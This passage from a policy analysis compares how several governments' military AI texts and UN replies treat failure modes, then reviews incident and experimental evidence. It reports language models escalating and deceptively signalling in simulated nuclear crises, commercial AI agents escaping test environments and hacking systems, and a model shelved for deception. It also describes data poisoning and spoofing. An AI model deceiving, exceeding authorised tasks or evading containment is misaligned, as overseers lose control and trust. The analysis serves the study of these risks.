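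This safeguard may fail because checking a program that is usually right is monotonous work. In the same table, the department lists difficulty in keeping up "attention and accuracy in monotonous conditions" among human weaknesses.

### Enemies and suppliers

Indian officials focus mainly on attacks by adversaries. At the launch of the ETAI framework in October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, said that AI must work as intended and also withstand such attacks. Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, spoke more broadly of preventing "mission failures and unintended consequences". The official account of these speeches does not specify how AI might fail, and neither do the framework's five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Of the four countries, India comes closest to publicly naming only principles, though the framework's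 detailed criteria may well be more specific.

DRDO describes how each principle leads to criteria and then to measures that developers carry out. For data poisoning, the principle would be safety and security. A criterion might be that nobody has altered the training data, and a measure might be a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a file. Gowri recommends hashes, but as a personal proposal rather than part of the framework. Hashes would reveal that someone had switched one label among 10,000 images, but they would not expose an image that was misleading from the start, such as a photograph of an inflatable tank labelled as a real one. According to Gowri, a team would face no legal penalty for ignoring tampering that an evaluator found.

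Canada's main list of risks covers enemies more briefly. The department writes that the risks in a defence setting "also include leaks, cyber-attacks, inadvertent exposure of intelligence equities, manipulation, and bias". "Manipulation" probably refers to interference with AI, but it could also mean influencing people.

Japan's basic policy is more specific. It includes defence against attacks on AI models and datasets in one of its seven priority areas, and calls for protection against outsiders who might alter data. An annex to the 2025 guideline also names poisoning and evasion, a form of spoofing, and lists software that engineers can use to generate such attacks and test their own models. However, these tools are reference material, and the guideline requires only that projects consider security controls.

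Only Canada's official text treats dependence on others as a hazard at any length. It says that potential adversaries constantly target allies, companies and universities, which makes "our reliance on AI partners a potential source of strategic vulnerability". The danger it describes is an enemy getting in through a partner, by industrial espionage or a weak supply chain. In the British fear of a "kill switch", the partner itself is the threat. A Canadian team that followed the strategy's call for secure partnerships might vet a supplier's staff and components without asking whether the supplier could switch off the product.

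In India, the warning comes from the analyst Gowri rather than the framework. Gowri writes that the country runs open-source language models on Western cloud systems, and calls for a national cloud and Indian models. The armed forces have since moved in that direction. In October 2026 they signed an agreement with the Indian company Sarvam to develop "sovereign" AI, including for decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The Australian workshop's 20 topics also include sovereign and supply-chain concerns.

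Japan's Ministry of Defense considers it unrealistic for its own personnel to handle all AI work, so it treats outside help as necessary. The tools in its 2025 annex come from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit.

### Over-reliance and Japan's review of new equipment

Japan's basic policy names automation bias (*jidōka baiasu*, a direct translation of the English term). It takes the passage from guidelines that two civilian ministries issued for business in April 2024. The defence ministry noted that not all of the guidelines suit defence, but it singled out this passage as important for its own work. Canada comes close to naming automation bias when it warns against "an inappropriate reliance on automated decision systems".

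The 2025 guideline turns the warning into a check. Suppose that engineers want to build an uncrewed boat whose AI identifies targets and passes them to a remote operator, who decides whether to fire. The project would go through these steps:

1. The ministry asks whether the AI's output affects any part of the system with destructive power. On this boat it does, so the project needs a full review.
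2. Before the project starts, a panel that includes legal specialists reviews the concept. It asks whether the boat can distinguish military targets from civilians and whether humans stay involved in its use. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the ministry cancels the project.
3. AI specialists inside the ministry review the project before it starts, then before design approval, testing and operation. One of their questions is whether the design includes measures to prevent excessive dependence on the AI.
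4. The guideline encourages trials with the units that will use the boat, and further improvements, before those units take over the management of its risks.

This is the most complete path from a hazard to a required action in the four countries' texts. Its weak point is the evidence that reviewers might accept in the third step. The annex suggests a nine-question American survey of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". Operators who wrongly trust a poor recognition program could score well on it. A more direct test would insert known false targets into training sessions and count how many the operators approve.

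The sorting rule also subjects advisory software to less scrutiny. A program that ranks targets for a headquarters would probably count as low risk and skip both reviews, because its own system contains no weapon. The project team would still have to check it against the technical requirements, including the one on excessive dependence. Japan therefore covers more of this software than the US directive does, but relies on the project team to assess its own work.

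### Escalation and late adoption

Of these sources, only the Australian workshop mentions de-escalation by name. Australian Defence Magazine lists de-escalation among the 20 topics, along with human factors, resilience, and test and evaluation. To address such topics, Devitt and colleagues propose a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance. They recommend "repeated testing, prototyping and reviewing" from design to deployment, as quoted in iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*.

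A team designing a patrol drone could use the method to address escalation by listing in the matrix the risk that another navy mistakes a close approach for an attack. It could then test flight paths that keep a greater distance, and retest them after each major software change. But the method is only advice, so a team under pressure could drop the entry. The department is more firmly committed to legal reviews of new weapons, but these don't rule out escalation, because a lawful drone can still alarm a foreign captain.

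Canada wants to develop confidence-building measures with other countries and to open channels for discussing accidents, "unexpected system behaviour" and the "emergent effects" that the 2018 American strategy also mentioned. Neither Japanese text mentions escalation.

Three of the four countries' texts also treat slow adoption as a danger. Canada fears losing "our credibility and relevance as a fighting force", and wants more tolerance of risk and early failure in experiments. Japan's ministry says it must choose between becoming an efficient organisation and an outdated one, partly because a shrinking, ageing population leaves the forces short of recruits. This shortage makes automation attractive, but may also leave fewer people to check the results.

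The Australian report, as quoted in ICT Career's *Defence aims at AI ethics*, warns that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early without enough research may cause "inadvertent harms". The REAIM Call to Action of 2023 pairs the same dangers in nearly the same words. Either this wording came from the Australian report or both texts drew on an earlier one. If it came from the report, dozens of governments supported a statement containing language that Australia's own defence department had declined to adopt as its position.

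The Australian and Indian grades below are minimums, based on topic lists and official descriptions. A dash means that these sources are too brief to justify a grade of "absent".

| Failure mode | Canada, 2024 | Australia, 2021 | Japan, 2024 | Japan, 2025 | India, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Described: "inappropriate reliance" | Implied: human factors | Named, from civilian guidelines | Named, from the Political Declaration | – |
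| Spoofing and other manipulation | Described, barely: "manipulation" | Implied: resilience | Described: attacks on models and data | Named, as poisoning, in the annex | Described: attacks from adversaries |
| Brittleness | Described: rare events outside past data | Implied: repeated testing | Named, as domain shift | Named, as drift, in the annex | Implied: robustness |
| Escalation | Implied: confidence-building measures | Implied: de-escalation | Absent | Absent | – |
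| Loss of control: hijacking | Described: "cyber-attacks" | Implied: supply chain | Described: cyber-attacks on AI itself | Implied: security controls | Implied: security |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Implied: human in the loop | Implied: human factors | Implied: human involvement | Implied: operator control at the right time | – |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: "unexpected system behaviour" | Implied: governance | Named, on the likeliest reading: robots out of control | Implied: unexpected behaviour | Implied: "unintended consequences" |
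| Goal misspecification | Implied: defining problems properly | – | Implied: people identify the problem | Implied: trials with users | Implied: working as intended |

Japan's 2024 grade for a system acting against direction is generous, because it rests on a line in the civilian guidelines that developers should limit the risk of connected robots becoming uncontrollable. "Uncontrollable" there could mean that the robots are pursuing aims of their own or that they have broken down.

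### A wrongly set goal

The Canadian and Japanese texts, and the public accounts of the Australian and Indian ones, do not describe a system that does harm by pursuing a wrongly set goal. Canada's defence department explains that machine learning finds patterns in order to "optimize for a predefined goal", and lists as a weakness of AI that it cannot judge the importance of "the problem it is asked to solve". Together, these statements suggest that a machine will pursue a bad goal without noticing that it is bad. The department's strategy does not draw that conclusion, although it does promise tools to help teams define problems.

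Japan's Ministry of Defense comes even closer to naming this kind of failure, because it explains reinforcement learning, the method most likely to produce it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns the highest total. The ministry's basic policy lists this as one of AI's five main functions and separately sets out plans to use AI to help uncrewed vehicles decide how to act, but it does not warn that the reward might be wrong.

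For example, the designers of an uncrewed patrol boat might want it to watch a quiet strait for submarines, but give it one point for each vessel it identifies. If 40 ferries a day use a nearby harbour and one submarine a week passes through the strait, the boat earns 280 points a week at the harbour and one in the strait. It will learn to circle the harbour, even though no enemy has deceived it and conditions have not changed since its training.

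The ministry's main safeguard is that people must identify the problem before they turn to AI. The boat's designers correctly identified theirs as guarding the strait, but they made a mistake when they turned that aim into a score. The 2025 guideline's trials with users would probably expose the mistake, because sailors would soon notice a patrol boat that never left the harbour. A flaw that appeared only in wartime would be much harder to catch.

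Both Japanese texts also leave out hand-written rules. They limit "AI" to systems that use machine learning, and the basic policy explicitly distinguishes these from older rule-based software. The Patriot that mistook a British Tornado for a missile classified it by rules of that older kind, so a new air-defence system built on similar rules would not need the guideline's reviews.

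## China, Russia and the replies to the United Nations

China and Russia publish little military AI strategy, so their statements to other governments are the best guide to what they think can go wrong. China has explained its position to diplomats several times since 2021. Russia showed part of its position in November 2026, when it objected to other countries' wording in talks on autonomous weapons. Both also replied in 2025 when the United Nations asked its members about military AI, a rare case of many governments answering the same question at once.

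### China's fear of "absolute military advantage"

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sent its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. In it, China urges all countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It fears that doing so would deepen strategic miscalculation, undermine mutual trust, escalate conflicts and upset the global balance, so escalation counts as "named".

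China gives a political cause for it. If one country's AI could find all of its rival's submarines at sea, the rival might strike early in a crisis even if every system on both sides worked properly, so better testing would not help. The argument also suits China, because a rule against seeking absolute advantage would restrict the leading country most.

The technical safeguards take up less space. Weapons must be under human control, and countries must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". This goes further in one respect than the American principle on switching systems off, because an operator could suspend a weapon without first establishing that it was misbehaving. But a drone cannot receive the order if an enemy has jammed its radio link, and the paper does not require a weapon to stop by itself when its link fails.

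China also asks countries to avoid "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo ranks adopting AI too slowly as a greater danger than adopting it too early.

Later Chinese texts repeat much of this language. The call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security appears in the 2021 paper, the working paper on autonomous weapons that China (2022) circulated the following July, China's 2025 reply to the United Nations, and its account of its position at the 2026 REAIM summit. This repetition suggests that China's position is settled, but it doesn't show new thinking about how AI fails.

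China's statements differ in how specifically they describe the hazards. In its 2025 reply, China still warns of "misunderstandings and miscalculations" and adds a call for a system of testing and assessment, but no longer mentions suspension. At the summit in February 2026, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department presented the idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives the official readout, in which Li called for prudence, human control of weapons and "AI for good". Li also said that China would keep modernising its forces with AI but would not enter an arms race. Because a readout condenses a speech, gaps in the last column below are weaker evidence of omission than gaps in the other columns.

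| Failure mode | Position paper, 2021 | Reply to the UN, 2025 | Summit readout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied: operator training | Implied: personnel training | Absent |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Implied: "AI data security" | Implied at most: "safe" AI | Absent |
| Brittleness | Implied: reliability, attention to the "combat environment" | Implied: testing and assessment | Absent |
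| Escalation | Named | Described: "miscalculations" | Implied: "strategic balance and stability" |
| Loss of control: hijacking | Implied: "security" | Implied at most: "safe" AI | Absent |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Implied: human control | Implied: human control | Implied: human control |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Implied: suspension at any time | Implied: "controllable" AI | Implied: weapons "always" under human control |
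| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Two of the 2025 grades depend on translation. In the UN's English translation, China asks that AI remain "safe, reliable and controllable". What appears to be the same text on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' website has "secure" instead of "safe". The drafters used one Chinese word, *anquan*, which covers both ideas, but an English reader may take the first version as a warning about accidents and the second as a warning about hackers.

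China's civilian AI safety framework does treat loss of control as a risk, so Chinese officials know the idea. But the framework is a separate document with a different purpose, and it does not affect the military texts' grades above.

The official readout does not explain why China declined to sign the summit's declaration. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, attributed the decision to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and to a belief that the rules could entrench Western technological dominance. Jin also thought that both China and the United States found the text too general to deal with dangers such as misjudgement on the battlefield. That is a fair criticism of many declarations, but the Chinese statements are even more general. Jin's more convincing explanation is that secrecy makes any rule on military AI hard to verify, and each side fears that the other would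 cheat.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This matters because China had not joined the similar commitment that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022. The understanding's grade for escalation is "implied" because it is a safeguard against one route to nuclear war.

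China's understanding with Biden is narrower than the 2022 wording, which also covers the actions that inform a decision. If an early-warning program mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president with eight minutes to respond ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision and both governments would have honored the understanding. Japan seems to have thought more was needed. In its reply to the United Nations five months later, it welcomed the three-power commitment and called on the other nuclear-weapon states to make the same one. China's reply, written the same day, mentions neither nuclear weapons nor the understanding with Biden.

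In its reply, Pakistan warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to miscalculation and accidental escalation, and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Yet neither Pakistan nor any other nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution on the subject that October. A government can accept the principle of human control and still object to a resolution's other paragraphs, or to letting states without nuclear weapons set the terms. The votes are therefore poor evidence that these governments think the danger is small.

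Pakistan also described a danger that combines two of the failure modes. It wrote that AI-assisted surveillance can give a state "a false sense of confidence" when it considers a pre-emptive strike on an opponent's nuclear forces. This resembles automation bias in a government instead of a single operator. Leaders trust AI output indicating that every launcher has been found, and they start a war because of it.

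### One question and 31 replies

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, on 24 December 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and encouraged states to address "opportunities and challenges". It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. The wording of the request left each state free to decide which hazards to raise.

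Thirty-one member states, about one in six, and the European Union replied by the deadline of 11 April 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarizes the replies and then reproduces them. The 31 states include China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

The summary lists more hazards than most texts that governments have negotiated. Its general concerns include less time for decisions, "loss of human control" and "excessive trust by humans in AI applications". It warns that speed or technical failures could cause unintended escalation. It lists twelve more risks under technology, including malfunction, design flaws, data poisoning, automation bias and reliance on outside suppliers.

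Two of these entries are worded narrowly. The summary attributes automation bias to "insufficiently trained human operators", but training can also cause it, as the Patriot case suggests. The summary also lists "unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters". This excludes goal misspecification, because a system with a badly chosen objective does not diverge from its design. The usual umbrella phrase could have included it.

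The summary also omits how many governments raised each point, but this can be counted from the replies. They are in alphabetical order. The first 21 run from Argentina to Norway, and the ten that follow include Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Of the first 21, ten use the word "escalation" for a risk of military AI, and China describes the risk without using the word. Only the Netherlands and Norway in this group use the term "automation bias". Chile, Finland, India, Iran, Israel and New Zealand neither name nor describe any of the six failure modes, although some of them mention corresponding safeguards.

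| Failure mode | Clearest statement among the 21 replies | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Norway: users may rely too much on a system's outputs | Named |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Mexico: "data poisoning" | Named |
| Brittleness | Netherlands: systems poorly adapted to their context | Described |
| Escalation | Netherlands: AI analyses that do not match military intentions | Named |
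| Loss of control: hijacking | Norway: malicious exploitation of weaknesses in technology | Described |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | Argentina: less time for human decisions | Described |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | Greece: generative AI that adapts by itself in battle | Described |
| Goal misspecification | France: commanders check results against their orders | Implied |

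The ten governments that mention escalation mean different things by it. France treats it as a matter of misuse, listing it among the risks that AI can worsen "in the wrong hands". The Dutch reply describes an accident in which AI speeds up decisions and leaders act on its mistaken analysis of the other side's intentions. Norway points to automated responses in cyberspace. If a program responds to an intrusion by attacking the server it came from, and the intruder was using a server in a third country, the program may attack that country before any official knows about it.

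Several governments also expect AI to calm crises. Austria warns of unintended escalation but also suggests that better analysis of sensor data could help leaders de-escalate. Which effect prevails probably depends on whether the analysis is right and whether leaders use the time it saves them.

The meaning of "loss of control" is as unclear in these replies as elsewhere. El Salvador warns of "loss or surrogacy of control", in which "surrogacy" probably means handing decisions to a machine. Norway uses the phrase for two problems: the loss of "meaningful human control" over systems that support combat, and dependence on commercial suppliers, which can leave a military without control over updates to its own software. Greece does not use the phrase, but comes closest to describing a machine that acts against its instructions. It worries that generative AI might invent new solutions and keep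 learning during a battle, and it wants firm limits on such systems to prevent unintended behaviour.

Most of the replies offer human control as the remedy, but a few governments question how much it helps. The Netherlands argues that more human control does not by itself make AI more responsible, and that the right amount varies from case to case. Indonesia supports "meaningful human control" but wants agreement on what "meaningful" requires in practice. Egypt observes that governments say humans remain in control, but that some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous anyway. Mexico would ban weapons that have no way to cancel an attack once someone finds it unwarranted, a proposal that is easier to test than any of the others.

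None of the 21 replies describes a wrongly set goal. The French safeguard comes closest to catching one, because the commander compares the result with the orders given, not with the system's own goal. The Dutch call for testers to establish whether AI behaves as its designers intended would help less, because the mistake could be in the design itself.

### Borrowed sentences and missing hazards

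Some of the replies draw on earlier international texts, so they are not fully independent. Chile's sentence on nuclear weapons follows the nuclear clause of the 2024 REAIM text almost word for word. Japan repeats the measure on well-defined uses from the US-led Political Declaration. Israel, which had recently endorsed the Declaration, lists its measures on legal review, oversight by senior officials and appropriate care, but omits those on automation bias, testing and switching systems off. Israel presents its list as a selection, so it does not reject the measures it omits, but the list favours duties about people and procedure over measures that acknowledge the technology can fail.

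Japan's reply is the best evidence that a state may know of more risks than it lists. Nine months earlier, its defence ministry had named automation bias and domain shift in its basic policy on AI. The reply cites that policy at length for its seven priority areas, but gives the risks as misuse, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, arising from "bias, unintended consequences and other factors". It omits the ministry's two more exact terms. Diplomats wrote the reply for an audience interested in peace and security, and they chose the dangers that one state poses to another.

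The same thing happened when GC REAIM, whose experts had no government to protect, sent the Secretary-General a note on the same question. The commission warned about arms races, faster escalation and errors in identifying targets. It did not mention automation bias or brittleness, both of which it named in its main report later that year. The commissioners described the note as non-exhaustive, and their work was unfinished, but the question itself seems to have led them to focus on strategy rather than engineering.

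Some governments objected to the terms of the debate instead of naming more hazards. Iran called the phrase "responsible application" too abstract and open to political abuse, and wanted "peaceful application" in its place. It also thought it premature to say that humanitarian law applies in full to AI. Lithuania feared that careful states would accept restrictions while irresponsible ones refused them. India asked others not to stigmatise the technology. These positions concern who should be free to use AI, and none of them depends on a view of how AI fails.

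The Secretary-General recommended that states set up "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The UN General Assembly agreed only to informal exchanges in 2026, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Assembly's resolution 80/58, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, has the same title as its predecessor, but the United States switched to voting against it.

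### Russia and the talks on autonomous weapons

A dedicated group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report containing elements for a future agreement. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states backed the report. It describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

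This wording classifies weapons by what they can do, so it covers a weapon whether the weapon works well or badly. Because of the condition about human intervention, a weapon is arguably not autonomous if an operator has to approve each strike, even when the operator approves everything without looking. The definition, which the experts spent three years developing, may therefore exclude the case in which automation bias does the most harm.

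In another respect, the characterisation may be very broad. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the phrase this replaced covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new phrase, a sensor or an analysis program might count merely because it can send data to a targeting network. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

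If Sari is right, the new phrase could bring some decision-support software under the legal reviews that many states must carry out for new weapons. But the reviews would be difficult in practice, because the parts of a network that work together may differ from one strike to the next, and nobody could list every combination beforehand.

Groups outside government wanted more. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed the draft elements but called for several critical additions. The campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that a reference to bias in an earlier draft should specify "algorithmic bias", and called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but thought it a sufficient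 basis for negotiating a treaty.

Those negotiations did not follow. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status.

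The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, though other delegates suspected this was a tactic. Løvold favours a treaty and strongly criticises Russia and the United States, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from the two countries.

Russia receives no grade for any of the six failure modes on the basis of these objections, because they concern the binding commitments governments might make. They are consistent with a defence ministry that worries a great deal about unreliable weapons but prefers to deal with them privately, or with one that hardly worries at all. The United States took much the same side in Geneva, yet its own directive lists twelve ways an autonomous weapon can fail.

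## What incidents and experiments show about the same failure modes

Public evidence on how often military AI fails comes from accident inquiries, equipment tests, experiments on volunteers, simulated crises and reporting from two wars. The table rates how well this evidence supports the claim that each failure mode occurs in military use. "Strong" means an official inquiry or an armed force's own staff found the failure, or an attempt to cause it, in a military setting. "Moderate" means realistic exercises or experiments suggest that the failure occurs in military use. "Weak" means the evidence comes only from simulations, civilian systems or disputed claims.

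| Failure mode | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The Patriot inquiry; a nine-country experiment on civilians | Strong for older automation, moderate for modern AI |
| Brittleness | Pentagon accuracy figures; an Air Force test | Strong |
| Spoofing and other manipulation | Tyres on Russian bombers; a field test with Marines | Strong for fooling sensors, weak for data poisoning |
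| Escalation | Language models in simulated crises | Weak |
| Loss of control: hijacking | A disputed claim about a captured drone | Weak |
| Loss of control: no time to intervene | The Patriot crew's one minute; the DASH-2 planning exercise | Moderate |
| Loss of control: system acts against direction | AI companies' tests of their own models | Weak |
| Goal misspecification | The Patriot's over-broad criteria | Strong for hand-written rules, weak for learned objectives |

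### Automation bias

The Patriot system that destroyed a British Tornado ran on hand-written rules, not modern AI. The largest study of these failure modes with modern AI is an experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In it, roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's.

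Each participant had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right about half the time.

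Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them, because in many rounds it matched their first answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a participant's first answer is right. If the advice is right half the time regardless of that answer, the two disagree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, however skilled the participant is. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

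Among people with the least AI experience, familiarity and knowledge, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent. It peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A short training course could therefore make a suspicious recruit more deferential. The decline is less certain than the rise, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

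Switching to defer to a well-tested algorithm was often sensible, since participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, little better than tossing a coin. Yet describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, while harder pictures raised it by 3.5. Participants seem to have switched more because the task was hard than because they had grounds to trust the advice.

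None of this involved soldiers on duty. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and they see no reason to expect them to differ from the public. That is plausible for a first look at a picture but less so for habits, because an operator who has watched a program be right 500 times has experience with it that a volunteer lacks.

There is much less evidence from command posts. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones, 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The range comes from earlier research and is a poor guide to how often officers would defer to any particular targeting program.

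The gravest wartime allegation concerns Lavender, a program that Israeli forces reportedly used to help select targets in Gaza. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, puts its false-positive rate at 10 to 20 per cent. Cole and Wilkinson note that Israel denies the allegations. Mackiewicz's list of AI-related incidents also calls for caution because it includes the American strikes on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021, which US investigators attributed mainly to human error. Counting every strike that involved a computer as an AI failure would make such failures look far better documented than they are.

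### Brittleness and spoofing

The Pentagon's figures are the best evidence of brittleness. Maven, the targeting software that NATO has also bought, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. The Air Force's experimental program did about as badly when its sensors and viewing angle changed.

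The Maven figures are more than two years old, and newer models may be much more accurate. A single accuracy rate also combines two different errors: missing a tank, which leaves an enemy in the field, and misidentifying a bus as a tank, which may get the passengers killed.

Enemies also make conditions worse on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are under camouflage. Camouflage counts as spoofing in the broad sense, since an opponent arranged it, but a program may fail for the same reason it does in fog, which is that it has only learned what a tank looks like in clear view.

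A field test shows how closely the two failures are related. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days teaching a detection system to recognise Marines as they walked about. Eight Marines then tried to approach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned to detect people walking, so the Marines could evade it by behaving oddly, without any technical knowledge.

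There is good evidence that armies try such tricks in war. For example, the United States confirmed that Russia put tyres on its bombers to confuse missiles. It is harder to tell how often they work, because a force that wastes a missile on a decoy has little reason to announce it. No confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military system's training data appears to be public.

Documented cases of hijacking are equally scarce. Iran said in 2011 that its specialists had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer said at the time that false navigation signals had led the drone to land in Iran. That would have been spoofing rather than hijacking, because the drone would still have been following its own instructions.

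### Escalation in simulated crises

Most evidence on AI and escalation comes from games in which language models play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries, and every turn each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

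Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis, reasoned at length about what the opponent believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under heavy pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

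The two studies used different rules, so they do not show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive. They suggest that better reasoning alone does not make models more restrained. Companies have released stronger models since Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control, where a model has more opportunities to choose restraint than in a crisis already under way.

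Critics can fairly object that when a model plays a president in a simulation, its mistakes have no real consequences. It also faces no cabinet, no allies and no general who might refuse to pass on its order. It may respond as if the exercise were a game to win. The list of available actions affects the result too, because a player choosing at random from a list full of attacks would look belligerent. And armed forces are buying models to draft plans and sort intelligence, not to decide whether to go to war.

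*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Neither group had anything at stake, so a lack of stakes cannot easily explain the difference.

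The objection about command structures is stronger, because staff can reject a planning assistant's draft, and simulations of a lone leader don't measure how often they would. An aggressive model becomes dangerous mainly through automation bias, when people approve its drafts without thinking.

The closest real event predates modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such, but the error could have led to war if he had trusted the system. No public account traces an escalation between states to a modern AI system, so the evidence remains weak. Relying on experience to learn about this risk is also dangerous, since one confirmed case could be a catastrophe.

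### Bad objectives and systems that act against direction

The Patriot's targeting criteria are still the clearest military example of goal misspecification. For systems that learn, the evidence comes from companies that test commercial models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved a planned model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In December, Reuters also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

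These disclosures are good evidence that advanced models sometimes act against direction, because the companies had commercial reasons not to publish them. They are weaker evidence about the cause. An agent that leaves its test environment may be pursuing its assigned task by a route nobody thought to forbid, which would be misspecification, or it may be disregarding a limit its operators set. An investigator needs the exact instructions to tell these apart, and short public summaries seldom include them.

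The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models has shortened the time it takes a model to get from a company's laboratory to military use. OpenAI's decision shows that testing can catch a bad model before release. But a company's testers may not know what tasks, data and tools a military customer will give the model, and a fault could appear only under those conditions. No public report describes a fielded weapon that knowingly disregarded its operators, so the evidence for military use is weak, though it is becoming more relevant.

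### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack, and other outlets summarised its findings in stark terms. One such summary, Ruberry (2026), is titled *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

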